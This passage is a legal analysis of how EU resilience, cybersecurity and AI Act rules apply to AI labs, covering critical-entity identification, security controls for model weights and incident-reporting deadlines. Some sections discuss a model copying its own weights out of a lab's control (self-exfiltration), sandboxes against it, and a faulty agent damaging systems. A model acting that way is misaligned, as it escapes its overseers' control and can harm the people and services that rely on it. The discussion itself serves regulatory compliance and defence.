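- An incident would significantly disrupt its essential service, or other essential services that depend on it.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines and reporting template* (2025) says that a state must identify any company that meets all three criteria. In practice, the third criterion leaves the state a lot of room for judgement.

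### Where the servers are

In the European Commission's view, whether a country can identify a company as a critical entity depends on whether the company's infrastructure is physically there, not on where the company is established. The main-establishment test in NIS2 does not apply. If Company A served Europe from a data centre in Sweden, Sweden could identify it, even though Ireland supervises it under NIS2. If it had data centres in Sweden and Spain, both countries could.

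If A served Europe entirely from Virginia, no member state could identify it as a critical entity under CER. This looks like a gap in the directive, because a state could find in its risk assessment that its hospitals rely heavily on an American model and still have no power to identify the lab.

It is less clear whether a lab that rents its servers meets the location criterion, because Article 6 refers to the company's infrastructure without saying whether the company must own it. CER's definition of critical infrastructure includes a system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. The software that runs a model and assigns requests to chips is such a system, and the lab owns it even when it rents the servers. A lab that rents servers in Sweden could therefore meet the criterion there, although Sweden might find it simpler to identify the data centre's owner as the critical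 entity.

### Whether losing a hosted model would be serious enough

Article 7 lists six factors for judging how serious a disruption would be:

- the number of users;
- how far other sectors depend on the service;
- the degree and duration of the possible harm;
- the company's market share;
- the area affected;
- the availability of alternatives.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of them, but states may set their own.

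The largest labs, such as OpenAI, are the strongest candidates for identification as critical entities if states look only at user numbers. But the monthly user count for ChatGPT search includes both people who asked one question about a recipe and people who use it for work all day. The Commission's guidelines encourage states to consider how heavily users rely on a service and to count people whom an outage would affect indirectly. An API with 200 customers could therefore matter more than a chatbot with millions of users if those customers included ambulance services.

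If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, it can manage an outage because doctors can read the notes themselves, though more slowly. An hour's outage could lead to deaths at an emergency call centre that uses the model to translate calls and no longer employs interpreters at night. The call centre's reliance on the model is therefore a much stronger reason to identify the provider as a critical entity.

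Whether a lab is a critical entity depends heavily on the alternatives to its models. The guidelines suggest considering how quickly users could switch, how good the replacement would be and what it would cost. A lab could argue that several companies sell similar models, and that a customer can often switch to a rival by changing a few lines of code. This argument is good for simple uses, but weaker for a customer whose fine-tuned model exists only on the lab's servers, or who would have to repeat months of testing before trusting another model. Rivals also might not have enough spare chips for everyone if the largest provider failed and its customers all switched at once.

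The guidelines recommend weighing a company's market share together with how much others depend on it, because a small company can be critical if nobody else can provide its service.

A model built into several critical services with no fallback plausibly meets the third criterion, but a general-purpose assistant probably doesn't if its users can do without it for a day. User statistics don't measure how many services depend on a model with no fallback, but the services' own risk assessments may provide better evidence. Hospitals, water companies and grid operators that a state identifies as critical entities must assess their dependence on other sectors within nine months of being notified. A state that notified them by the latest date the deadlines allow, 17 August 2026, should have those assessments by May 2027 and could then add a model provider to its list.

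All of this concerns the loss of a service. Theft of the model weights would not normally count as such a loss, because the lab's own copy would keep running. It also does not matter whether the AI Act classes the model as posing systemic risk.

### Why identification brings few duties under CER

Article 8 exempts critical entities in digital infrastructure, banking and financial market infrastructure from most of the directive. They do not have to assess risks, take resilience measures or report incidents under CER, and its rules on inspections and penalties do not apply to them. They are also exempt from the special regime for companies that provide essential services in six or more member states, so a lab with customers in all 27 would not come under it.

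According to recital 20, the EU legislature considered NIS2's physical protection requirements at least equivalent to CER's. It still wanted member states to identify digital companies as critical entities because critical entities in every other sector rely on them.

The exemption covers Article 14, which requires states to let critical entities request background checks on people in sensitive roles, including checks of criminal records held in other EU countries. A lab that wants to vet staff with access to its model weights therefore can't rely on Article 14 and would need a basis in national law.

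Member states must still help a lab identified as a critical entity become more resilient, for example with guidance, training and exercises, and may give it money where the public interest justifies it. They may also set stricter national rules for digital infrastructure, such as requiring a second site that can take over after a fire.

### What identification changes

Under Articles 2(3) and 3(1)(f) of NIS2, every critical entity is an essential entity, whatever its size. A company can therefore come under NIS2 without realising it (DLA Piper, 2026). A large cloud provider is already essential, so identification as a critical entity would not change its tier. A 30-person lab that hosts a model would normally be outside NIS2, but identification would put it in the stricter, essential tier.

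This applies only to companies that a state identifies under CER. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that states may also designate companies in other sectors under purely national law, without applying the Article 6 criteria. A state could use such a law to designate a lab that only publishes weights. The lab would have the duties set by that law, but it would not be a critical entity under CER, so the designation should not make it an essential entity.

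A member state must notify both the company and the NIS2 authorities within a month of identifying the company as a critical entity. If the company is in the digital infrastructure sector, the state must also tell it that it has no resilience or reporting duties under CER unless national law adds some.

CER may affect a lab that is not a critical entity, because its customers may be. A hospital that a state has identified as a critical entity must plan how to recover from disruption, including by looking for alternative suppliers. If it relies on A's API, it may ask A for evidence of a backup site, or insist on a contract that lets it move to another model quickly. The AI Act's incident rules also use CER's definition of critical infrastructure, and they apply whether or not the model provider is a critical entity.

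### Germany and Austria

Germany's CER law, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, took effect on 17 March 2026. Schmidt (2026) describes it as the country's first cross-sector minimum standards for physical protection. Like the directive, the law exempts information technology and telecommunications from most duties, including risk assessments, resilience plans and incident reports (*Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Operators in this sector must still register their critical installations.

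Under CER, a company can wait for the state to contact it, but in Germany operators must register critical installations themselves. An installation normally becomes critical when it reaches a threshold, and its operator then has three months to register it. Failing to register risks a fine of up to €100,000. If the civil protection office suspects that an operator should have registered, it can demand documents, and refusing to provide them can cost up to €1 million.

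The standard threshold is 500,000 residents supplied by one installation, which is hard to apply to a hosted model. A lab with two million German users may send each request to whichever of five data centres has spare capacity, so it is unclear how many residents each one supplies. The interior ministry can also declare an installation critical or not critical regardless of the threshold. For example, it could declare a small data centre critical if it ran a model that emergency services relied on.

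The ordinance that will set the detailed categories and thresholds was still a draft in June 2026. According to TeleTrusT (2026), a German IT security association, it would replace the existing ordinance on critical installations for both cybersecurity and physical resilience. Bitkom (2026), which represents the digital industry, objected that the draft needed clearer criteria for cloud, hosting and other services where many customers share the same systems. It was concerned that broad definitions and rules for adding installations together could cover more companies than the thresholds justify. A lab with several small clusters would have the same concern.

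The KRITIS-Dachgesetz may have changed since March. Born (2026), in *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz*, reported that the government had agreed on changes to it and to the BSI Act before the summer break, so a company should check the current version.

Austria also sets thresholds by regulation. A January draft from the Austrian Interior Ministry (2026) has separate sections for digital infrastructure, energy, transport and other sectors. It lists the thresholds under the heading of security incidents, which suggests they measure the effects of an incident more than the number of people an installation normally supplies. Neither country has created a category for AI companies.

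### Late and confidential lists

Several states were late in implementing CER or identifying critical entities. Most governments had not implemented the directive by September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. In August 2026, Executive Digest's *Portugal atrasa definição das infraestruturas críticas em plena ameaça de ciberataques* (2026) reported that the responsible Portuguese body expected identification to take months. Teige (2026), in *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline*, found from a minister's reply to parliament that Denmark was still working on its list almost four months after the deadline. A lab that had heard nothing by December 2026 could not assume that every state had considered it and decided not to designate it.

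Outsiders may never learn whether a state has identified an AI company as a critical entity. CER requires each state to draw up a list of critical entities but doesn't require it to publish the list. Even the Commission receives only the number of critical entities in each sector and for each essential service, along with any thresholds, which a state may present as averages. German law also forbids Germany's reports to the Commission and parliament from including anything that could identify an operator. The absence of a public announcement is therefore weak evidence that no AI company is on a list.

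Secrecy is reasonable because a public list would show saboteurs where to strike, but it also makes it hard for customers and researchers to check whether a state has overlooked a service that many people depend on. In November 2026 the German interior ministry proposed further reducing disclosure about critical infrastructure. *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Anpassung von Transparenz-, Veröffentlichungs- und Informationspflichten* (Atug, 2026) sets out the objections of AG KRITIS, a group that campaigns on critical infrastructure. The group supports protecting infrastructure but disputes the assumption that less transparency brings more security.

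### Results for Companies A to D

| Company | Which states could identify it under CER | Effect on its NIS2 tier |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any state where it has infrastructure for its hosted models, if they count as a cloud service | None, because it would already be essential as a cloud provider |
| B | The state where its data centre is | None, because it is already essential |
| C | Every state where it has infrastructure for an essential service | None, because it is already essential |
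| D | None, while it offers only downloads | None |

Company C is the most likely of the four to be a critical entity, even if its own models are unimportant, because hospitals and public bodies may run entire systems on its cloud. Company B is much smaller, but it has only one data centre, so a fire could stop its whole service, while C could move work elsewhere. That would matter if a regional health service kept its records with B and had no other usable copy.

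Whether a member state could identify A as a critical entity depends on where its servers are and who has built its API into their work. A's Dublin office would not be enough for Ireland to identify it if A had no infrastructure in Ireland. If NIS2 covered A only for web search, no state could identify it under CER, because CER does not list search engines.

If D launched a hosted model that counted as a cloud service, and emergency call centres came to rely on it, the state where D ran the model could identify D as a critical entity. D would then move from the important to the essential tier, even though it has only 120 staff.

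## What security measures each law requires

NIS2 requires a covered company to secure all the systems it uses, including those used only for research. The AI Act's narrower security duty covers systemic-risk models and the physical infrastructure behind them. A company under both laws can run a single security programme. The programme must protect the model weights more strongly than NIS2 spells out to meet the AI Act, and include plans for backup, recovery and suppliers to meet NIS2.

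### What NIS2 requires

Article 21 of NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to a company's network and information systems. The measures must cover ten subjects, including risk analysis, incident handling, business continuity, supplier security, encryption, access control and staff training. When deciding how extensive its measures should be, a company may consider the state of the art, cost, its own size and exposure, and the likelihood and severity of an incident. Essential and important entities have the same duties here, though a small company can usually justify doing less.

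Article 20 of NIS2 requires members of the management body to approve and oversee the cybersecurity measures. They must also take training so that they know enough to judge the risks.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) fills in the detail for cloud, data-centre, managed-service and search providers. Its annex, on EUR-Lex, has 13 parts. These requirements matter most to a model provider:

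- The management body must review the security policy at least once a year, and at least one person must report to it directly on security.
- The company must document its risks, including any single point of failure, and decide how to treat each one. Management, or someone with the authority to manage risks, must accept whatever risk remains.
- People and software may have only the access they need, and the company must keep a register of access rights.
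- Systems that serve customers must be separate from those for development and testing.
- Backups must be on a different network from the main system and far enough away to survive a disaster there. The company must test that it can restore them.
- The company must run security tests and arrange independent reviews. Its own staff may do the reviews if they are outside the reporting line of the team under review.

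The annex requires a company to classify all its assets, including information, by sensitivity, criticality, risk and business value, and to protect each asset accordingly. It does not mention model weights, but the regulation's recitals confirm that the requirement covers intangible assets. A lab could hardly justify giving its weights less than the highest classification, because they may have cost hundreds of millions of euros to produce and a competitor could use them immediately.

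Many of the requirements apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible". A company that decides not to follow one of these must clearly record its reasons. For example, a 60-person lab might decide it can't afford a second data centre and rent standby capacity from a cloud company instead. Its authority could then examine whether that reasoning was sound.

The Commission based the annex on international standards, especially ISO/IEC 27001, which many software companies already follow. A lab certified to that standard will already meet many of the annex's requirements. However, a company can have only part of its business certified, so the lab needs to check that its certificate covers the systems the annex applies to.

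### What the AI Act requires

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a provider of a systemic-risk model to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or list any measures.

Recital 115 of the AI Act lists the threats the legislature had in mind: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, attempts to get around safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, with both digital and physical access controls. It also calls for protection throughout the model's lifecycle, including before launch, where appropriate.

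The Code of Practice provides the practical detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance by other appropriate means. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

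Under Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories protect their models well enough to keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level. They start by setting a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers they should expect. The goal must also account for the model's current and expected capabilities.

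Appendix 4 lists the measures for reaching that goal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter covers physical security and insider risks as well as cybersecurity. The rules are strictest for unreleased weights, meaning weights that the public can't download. A model that customers can use only through an API still has unreleased weights. For these, a signatory should:

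- keep a secure register of every device and location where it stores the weights;
- control access to those devices and raise an alert if someone copies weights to a device it does not manage;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only for legitimate use;
- authorise by name the people and software that may reach the weights, and audit that access at least every six months;
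- restrict physical access to the machines and inspect the sites for unauthorised people or devices;
- check the background of anyone who has access to the weights, or could reasonably obtain it.

Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. They may also phase in measures as a model becomes more capable, which makes sense when a training run's early results would be of little use to a thief.

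The commitment exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because stealing the weaker model would give an attacker little. A model can therefore lose its protection under the Code as soon as another company publishes the weights of a more capable one. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption, although a provider could argue that less protection is "adequate" for such a model. NIS2 has no such exemption either, and the weights of a less capable model may still be worth a lot to the company that sells access to it.

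### Whether NIS2 protects only availability

NIS2 would have little to do with model theft if its only purpose were to keep services running, because stealing a model does not interrupt the service. That can appear to be its purpose, since most of the categories it covers are services that other people rely on.

Article 6(2) of NIS2 defines the security of network and information systems as their ability to resist events that may compromise the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. Model weights are stored data, and copying them without permission compromises their confidentiality. Under Recital 88, companies should also address industrial espionage and risks to trade secrets in their dealings with others, including universities and research institutes. The implementing regulation makes the theft of trade secrets a ground for reporting an incident.

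A lab could argue more plausibly that NIS2 requires it to protect the weights as a business secret, but not to consider what a thief might do with them. Article 21 aims to prevent or minimise the impact of incidents on a company's customers and on other services. If someone used a stolen model to plan attacks on strangers, most of the victims would be neither. But the article also requires a company to take account of the severity of incidents, "including their societal and economic impact", when it decides which measures are proportionate. An authority could reasonably include the harm from misuse of a stolen model in that impact. The directive does not say so directly, though, and an authority used to dealing with outages and data breaches might not consider it.

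The main practical difference between the two laws on theft is whose losses a lab has to consider. Under NIS2, a lab could value its weights at what it would lose if a rival had them, while the AI Act requires it to consider the harm a thief could do to everyone else. For most software, the harm to others is similar to the owner's loss or close to zero. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, it could be far larger than the lab's own loss.

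### Which threats each law covers

NIS2 takes an "all-hazards approach", which covers hackers and dishonest employees as well as fires, floods, power cuts and human error. It doesn't specify how capable an attacker a company must be able to withstand, so the company has to work this out in its risk assessment, using information about current threats. It may take the cost of defending itself into account.

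The Code focuses on people and models that might take or sabotage the weights. It covers a flood at the data centre only if the flood creates a security problem, for example if unauthorised people can enter the building during the evacuation.

The Code does not list state-backed hackers among the attackers that every security goal must cover. A goal has to cover them only if the company should expect them to attack. A lab with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service was interested in it. However, stopping such a service may be beyond any company at present, and leaving states off the mandatory list avoids a promise that signatories would probably break. But it also lets a lab set a modest goal and then meet it. The AI Office would have to challenge the goal itself, which is harder than showing that a company failed to encrypt a file.

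The Code also treats the model as a possible insider threat. Signatories are meant to guard against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. One measure is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach while running code. The Safety and Security chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) counts self-exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach that signatories must report.

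NIS2 has no rule this specific, but its general rules offer some protection. The annex requires rules for access by "network and information systems" as well as by people, and the recitals give applications as an example of such systems. An AI agent that logs in to a lab's servers with its own credentials is such an application, so the lab must give it a separate identity, log what it does and limit its access to what its task needs. These rules would stop an agent from reading the weights if it had no reason to, but they would help much less with an agent that manages the training cluster.

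### Whether one set of controls is enough

Most security controls serve both laws, so a lab under both would waste money by building two security systems. Where the requirements differ, the lab can usually meet the stricter one. Some subjects appear in only one of the laws.

| Subject | Annex to Regulation 2024/2690 | Code of Practice, for unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where things are | Inventory of systems and other assets, in as much detail as the company needs | Register of every device and location that holds the weights |
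| Access | Least privilege, with reviews at intervals the company plans | Authorisation by name, with audits at least every six months |
| Encryption | Strength chosen by the company to suit each asset | At least 256-bit security |
| Background checks | Where the role requires them and as far as feasible | Everyone who has access to the weights or could reasonably obtain it |
| Outside review | Optional, since independent staff may do it | Regular external reviews, as appropriate to the risk |
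| Models as insiders | Only general rules on software access | Sandboxes and other measures against self-exfiltration |
| Backup and recovery | Plans, off-site copies and restoration tests | No general requirement |
| Suppliers | Selection criteria, contract terms and monitoring | No general requirement |

The two sets of rules are in tension over backups. NIS2 requires backup copies and some duplicate capacity, so that a fire doesn't end the service, but each extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. A lab can resolve this by keeping a few encrypted copies at well-guarded sites and entering each in the register. The annex supports this approach, because access controls on a backup must match the classification of the asset. The lab should avoid a general backup system that copies whole disks every night, weights included, to a storage company that nobody on the security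 team has checked.

Customers' audits raise a similar problem, because a bank or a hospital may ask to inspect a lab's systems, and the lab has good reason to keep outsiders away from the machines that hold the weights. An independent auditor's report will satisfy most customers. Under the annex, a company's own contracts with suppliers can also provide for such reports instead of a right to audit.

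The management duties in the Code and NIS2 are also compatible, though they differ in emphasis. Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider can satisfy this measure by making the executives who run research or products the owners of the risk and having an executive with no responsibility for either monitor it. NIS2 does not require this separation among senior managers. One board committee could oversee both systemic risk and cybersecurity, as long as the full management body still approved the NIS2 measures. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for dividing the four responsibilities, arguing that this part of the commitment most needs clarification.

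A lab that has combined its controls still has to prove compliance twice. The national authority will want to see the risk assessment, the test results and the reasons for any omissions, while the AI Office will want to know whether and why the remaining systemic risk is acceptable. A risk that a board has accepted under NIS2 because a fix would be expensive may still be unacceptable under the Code, because the Code's test is the danger to the public.

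### Why the AI Act does not appear to replace NIS2

Under Article 4 of NIS2, a company covered by NIS2 follows a sector-specific EU law instead of NIS2's security requirements if that law requires security measures that are at least equivalent in effect. The matching NIS2 rules on supervision and enforcement then don't apply either. Recital 28 confirms that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is such a law for financial companies.

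The AI Act probably doesn't do the same for model providers, so a lab is unlikely to answer to the AI Office alone on security. The main reason is that the requirements aren't equivalent. Article 4 of NIS2 requires equivalence with Article 21(1) and (2), which cover a company's systems as a whole, whereas Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act covers the model and its physical infrastructure. A lab could comply with the AI Act's security duty by guarding its weights perfectly, yet breach NIS2 by keeping customers' uploaded contracts on a badly protected server or having no plan for restoring its API after a fire.

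The Code doesn't fill this gap because it is voluntary, and Article 4 concerns what an EU legal act requires. The Code is stricter than the annex on protecting model weights, but it has no general rules on continuity or suppliers.

It is also doubtful that the AI Act is sector-specific, since it regulates a technology that companies in every sector use. This argument is weaker than the one about equivalence, because NIS2 does not define "sector-specific" and a court might treat model developers as a sector if the rules for them were comprehensive enough.

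Article 4 of NIS2 exempts companies, not individual files, from the directive's rules, and the other law's requirements must be compared with all of Article 21(1) and (2). This weighs against the more modest argument that the AI Act replaces NIS2 only for the weights. Splitting the duties would also be awkward in practice, because the same passwords, networks and staff protect the weights and the customers' data.

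The Commission's 2023 guidelines on Article 4 name only DORA, but they predate the AI Act, so the Act's omission from them proves little. The Act's own text is better evidence, because it nowhere states that it displaces NIS2. The legislature adopted the Act 18 months after NIS2 and DORA, so it could have followed DORA's clear example if it had wanted to displace NIS2.

NIS2 does not displace the AI Act either. Complying with the annex will help a lab show that its general security is sound, but it must still show that its protection is adequate for the model.

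### Weights on Company A's research cluster

Suppose Company A, the US lab with an office in Dublin, has trained a new model on a research cluster in Oregon. Customers can't reach the cluster, but any of the sixty researchers with accounts on it can copy the weights to a workstation. The training used more than 10^25 operations, and A hasn't yet decided whether to release the model.

NIS2 covers the cluster in principle, because Article 21 applies to the systems companies use "for their operations or for the provision of their services", and research is part of A's operations. The exclusion for in-house data centres doesn't exempt the cluster, because A comes under NIS2 as a cloud provider and its duties then extend to its other systems.

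Ireland's delay matters in this example because the 2018 Irish regulations follow the first NIS directive, which required digital providers to secure only the systems they used in offering their services. A research cluster that serves no customers probably falls outside that wording, but it would be covered once Ireland's new act took effect.

The result also depends on which company owns the cluster. If the Dublin office is only a branch, the cluster is one of the regulated company's own systems. If Dublin is a subsidiary, and only the subsidiary sells to European customers, A could argue that NIS2 covers the subsidiary but not the parent's cluster. The parent would then be a supplier whose security the subsidiary would have to assess. An authority might answer that the parent runs the servers behind the API and so provides the cloud service itself. A would be taking a considerable risk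 if it relied on its corporate structure as a reason to leave the cluster unprotected.

Under the AI Act, the security duty falls on the model's provider wherever its machines are, so ownership matters less. Whether the model has been released is more important, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models that have not reached the market. If A later releases the model, recital 115 and the Commission's 2025 guidelines support applying the duty to the model's whole lifecycle, from the main training run onward. A therefore has to protect the weights now if it might release the model.

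If A permanently keeps the model for its own researchers, the AI Act's duty may never apply. Recital 97 excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Whether this exclusion applies could be disputed, for example if A uses the model to write the code that runs its API. But a lab's most powerful model, kept private because it seemed too dangerous to sell, could fall outside the one EU law written to protect such models from theft. NIS2 would still apply to the cluster that stores the weights, because its duties do not depend on the model's release.

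A can meet most of the requirements of both laws with a few changes. It classifies the weights as its most sensitive asset, puts the cluster on a separate network from the API servers and logs every attempt to read the weight files. It then checks which of the 60 researchers need a copy, which is probably very few. The others can run experiments through an internal interface that returns the model's answers and limits how much data can leave. Restricting copies in this way satisfies the need-to-know rule in the annex and the Code's aim of limiting how many people have direct access to the weights.

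To follow the Code as well, A must find and register the copies already on workstations, delete those it doesn't need, encrypt the rest and run background checks on the engineers who keep direct access. If researchers let the model run as an agent on the cluster, they should keep it in a sandbox where it can't read its own weights. A's risk assessment under the annex might lead it to take some of these steps, but A could satisfy an authority without taking all of them.

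### How customers' contracts reach other providers

Customers that NIS2 covers must manage the risks from their direct suppliers, so a model provider outside the directive's scope may still have to meet some of its standards. Under Article 21, these customers must consider each supplier's weaknesses, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them.

The annex gives cloud companies and other digital providers more detailed instructions. Suppose Company C hosts a model made by a 30-person lab that is too small for NIS2, and the lab's engineers can log in to update it. Where appropriate, C's contract must require the lab to report incidents without undue delay, fix vulnerabilities, vet its staff, accept audits or supply audit reports, and return or destroy C's information when the contract ends. The contract must also cover subcontractors. If the lab breaks these terms, C can end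 the contract or claim damages. The NIS2 authority can't fine the lab and can only act against C for managing its suppliers badly.

Hospitals, water companies and most other customers don't have to follow the annex, because the regulation covers only digital providers. They have more freedom over contract terms, subject to national law. Banks have their own rules on technology suppliers under DORA.

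How much a customer can obtain depends on its bargaining power. A large cloud company buying from a small lab can set the terms. A small hospital that buys access to A's API with a credit card must accept A's standard terms or choose another supplier. The hospital may reduce the risk in other ways, such as removing patients' names before it sends a document or keeping a second model ready. It remains responsible under NIS2 regardless of A's terms.

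A company that downloads D's weights for free usually can't set security terms by contract. It accepts a licence that probably promises nothing about security, and D may not know that the company exists. The company has to protect itself by checking that the file is the one D published, testing it and running it where it can't reach sensitive systems. If the company gets the model through C's marketplace, C is the direct supplier and D is an indirect one. Recital 85 says only that companies "could consider" risks from indirect suppliers.

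EU bodies can also influence what customers ask for. Under Article 22, member states, the Commission and ENISA may jointly assess the risks in a critical supply chain, as they did for 5G networks, and covered companies must take the results into account. An assessment of hosted AI models could look at technical weaknesses, dependence on one provider and a foreign government's influence over that provider. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) describes the Commission's January 2026 proposal to overhaul the EU's Cybersecurity Act as the natural next step after the 2020 toolbox for 5G security. Stricter EU rules on suppliers would most affect labs based outside the EU.

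Contracts are a poor way to prevent model theft, because customers mainly want to protect their own data and keep their own services running. A hospital that sends patients' letters to A has good reason to ask who can read them, but it loses nothing directly if someone copies A's weights. Theft matters more to the hospital if it has paid A to fine-tune a model on its records, because a thief might be able to extract patients' details from the fine-tuned weights.

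## Reporting an incident under both regimes

A company covered by NIS2 has 24 hours to warn the national authorities of a significant incident. Under the AI Act's Code of Practice, the provider of a systemic-risk model has between two and 15 days to send the AI Office its first report of a serious incident. The two laws also define reportable incidents differently, so an outage is normally reportable only under NIS2, while the theft of model weights is usually reportable under both. If a provider's own model breaks into another company's systems, the AI Act is more likely to apply to the provider and NIS2 to the victim.

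### The NIS2 timeline

The European Union's *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022) requires up to four reports:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, saying whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries;
- an incident notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of the severity and impact and any technical traces of an attack;
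- a final report within one month of submitting the notification, describing the incident, its likely cause, the company's response and any effects across borders;
- if the incident is still going on at that point, a progress report instead, followed by a final report within one month of dealing with the incident.

The reports go to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some countries, to the supervising authority. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and must offer practical advice if the company asks. The company must also tell its customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to harm the service they receive. Reporting an incident does not in itself increase the company's liability.

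The final report's deadline depends on when the company submitted its notification, so a company that notifies after one day instead of three must finish its final report two days sooner.

A digital provider's reporting deadline runs from when it becomes aware of a significant incident. According to the recitals of Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, the provider is aware once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that such an incident has occurred, so a suspicious log entry is not enough by itself. The provider must assess a suspected incident promptly, including when the tip comes from a customer or a journalist, so it can't postpone the deadline by leaving an alert unread.

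### When an incident is significant under NIS2

Under the directive's general test, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption of the company's services, severe financial loss to the company or considerable damage to other people. Research organisations such as Company D can rely only on this test and any national guidance.

Cloud, data-centre, managed-service and search providers have more exact rules. Article 3 of the regulation, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* (2024), makes an incident significant if it meets any one of these criteria:

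- it causes the company a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower;
- it lets someone extract the company's trade secrets;
- it causes a death or considerable damage to someone's health;
- someone gains unauthorised access, apparently with malicious intent, that could severely disrupt operations;
- it meets one of the criteria for the particular type of service.

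The first three criteria also cover incidents that could have had these results but did not. The 5% figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €10 million. A lab with 60 staff and a turnover of €2 million would have to report a loss of more than €100,000. For Company B, which has a turnover of €120 million, the threshold is €500,000. Direct losses include lost revenue, compensation to customers and the cost of lawyers and outside investigators, but not fines.

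If at least two smaller incidents occur within six months and seem to have the same cause, the company must treat them as one significant incident once their combined cost passes the financial threshold.

For cloud providers, the European Commission's *Article 7 Significant incidents with regard to cloud computing service providers* (2024) adds four criteria.

| Effect on the cloud service | When it is significant |
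|---|---|
| The service is completely unavailable | After more than 30 minutes |
| The service is slow or lacks some functions | After more than one hour, if this affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller |
| A suspected malicious act compromises data related to the service | Always |
| Something else, such as a software fault, compromises that data | If this affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller |

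The 1 million limit is the smaller number for any service with more than 20 million EU users. If a hosted chatbot had as many EU users as ChatGPT search (a reported 185.6 million a month), an hour of slow answers for about 0.5% of them would be reportable.

A company that NIS2 covers only as a search engine has a similar user threshold but no minimum duration. Planned maintenance is not a significant incident for any of these providers.

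### The AI Act timeline

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which the law firm Latham & Watkins discusses in a note on the Commission's draft guidance. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

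- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act uses CER's definition of critical infrastructure but does not require the owner to be a critical entity. A small hospital's patient-record system could therefore qualify even if no government has listed the hospital as one. The disruption must also be both serious and irreversible, which is a harder condition to meet. A faulty agent that shut the record system down for a day might not meet it, but one that destroyed the only copy of the records would.

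The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for model providers, which the Act does not. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives these deadlines and the required contents of a report. The table shows both procedures.

| Deadline | NIS2 | AI Act, for companies following the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning | |
| 2 days | | First report, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
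| 72 hours | Incident notification | |
| 5 days | | First report, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | | First report, for a death |
| 15 days | | First report, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
| Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved | | Intermediate report |
| 1 month after the notification | Final report, or a progress report | |
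| 60 days after the incident is resolved | | Final report |

The Code's first deadlines start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. A provider must also report if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the harm.

The first report to the AI Office must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The provider notes anything it doesn't yet know. A later report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. Providers must keep the records for at least five years.

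NIS2 reports focus on systems and services, while AI Act reports focus on what the model did and whom it harmed. A company can use the same investigation for both but will rarely be able to send the same document.

### Stolen weights

Suppose Company B has its headquarters in the Netherlands and its best model poses systemic risk. At 18:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, a monitoring tool flags a large transfer from a server that holds the model's weights. B's staff investigate overnight. By 10:00 on Tuesday they are reasonably certain that an intruder has copied the weights, and the reporting periods under both regimes begin.

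| Latest time | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March, 10:00 | Early warning | Dutch CSIRT |
| Friday 5 March, 10:00 | Incident notification | Dutch CSIRT |
| Sunday 7 March | First report on a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
| Sunday 4 April | First intermediate report | AI Office |
| Monday 5 April | Final report, or a progress report | Dutch CSIRT |

The last two dates assume that B files the earlier reports at the deadline.

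Under NIS2, the theft should count as a significant incident because of the trade-secret criterion. The regulation takes its definition of a trade secret from a 2016 directive, which sets three conditions: the information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a model that B sells only through an API easily meet the first two, since a competitor with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training.

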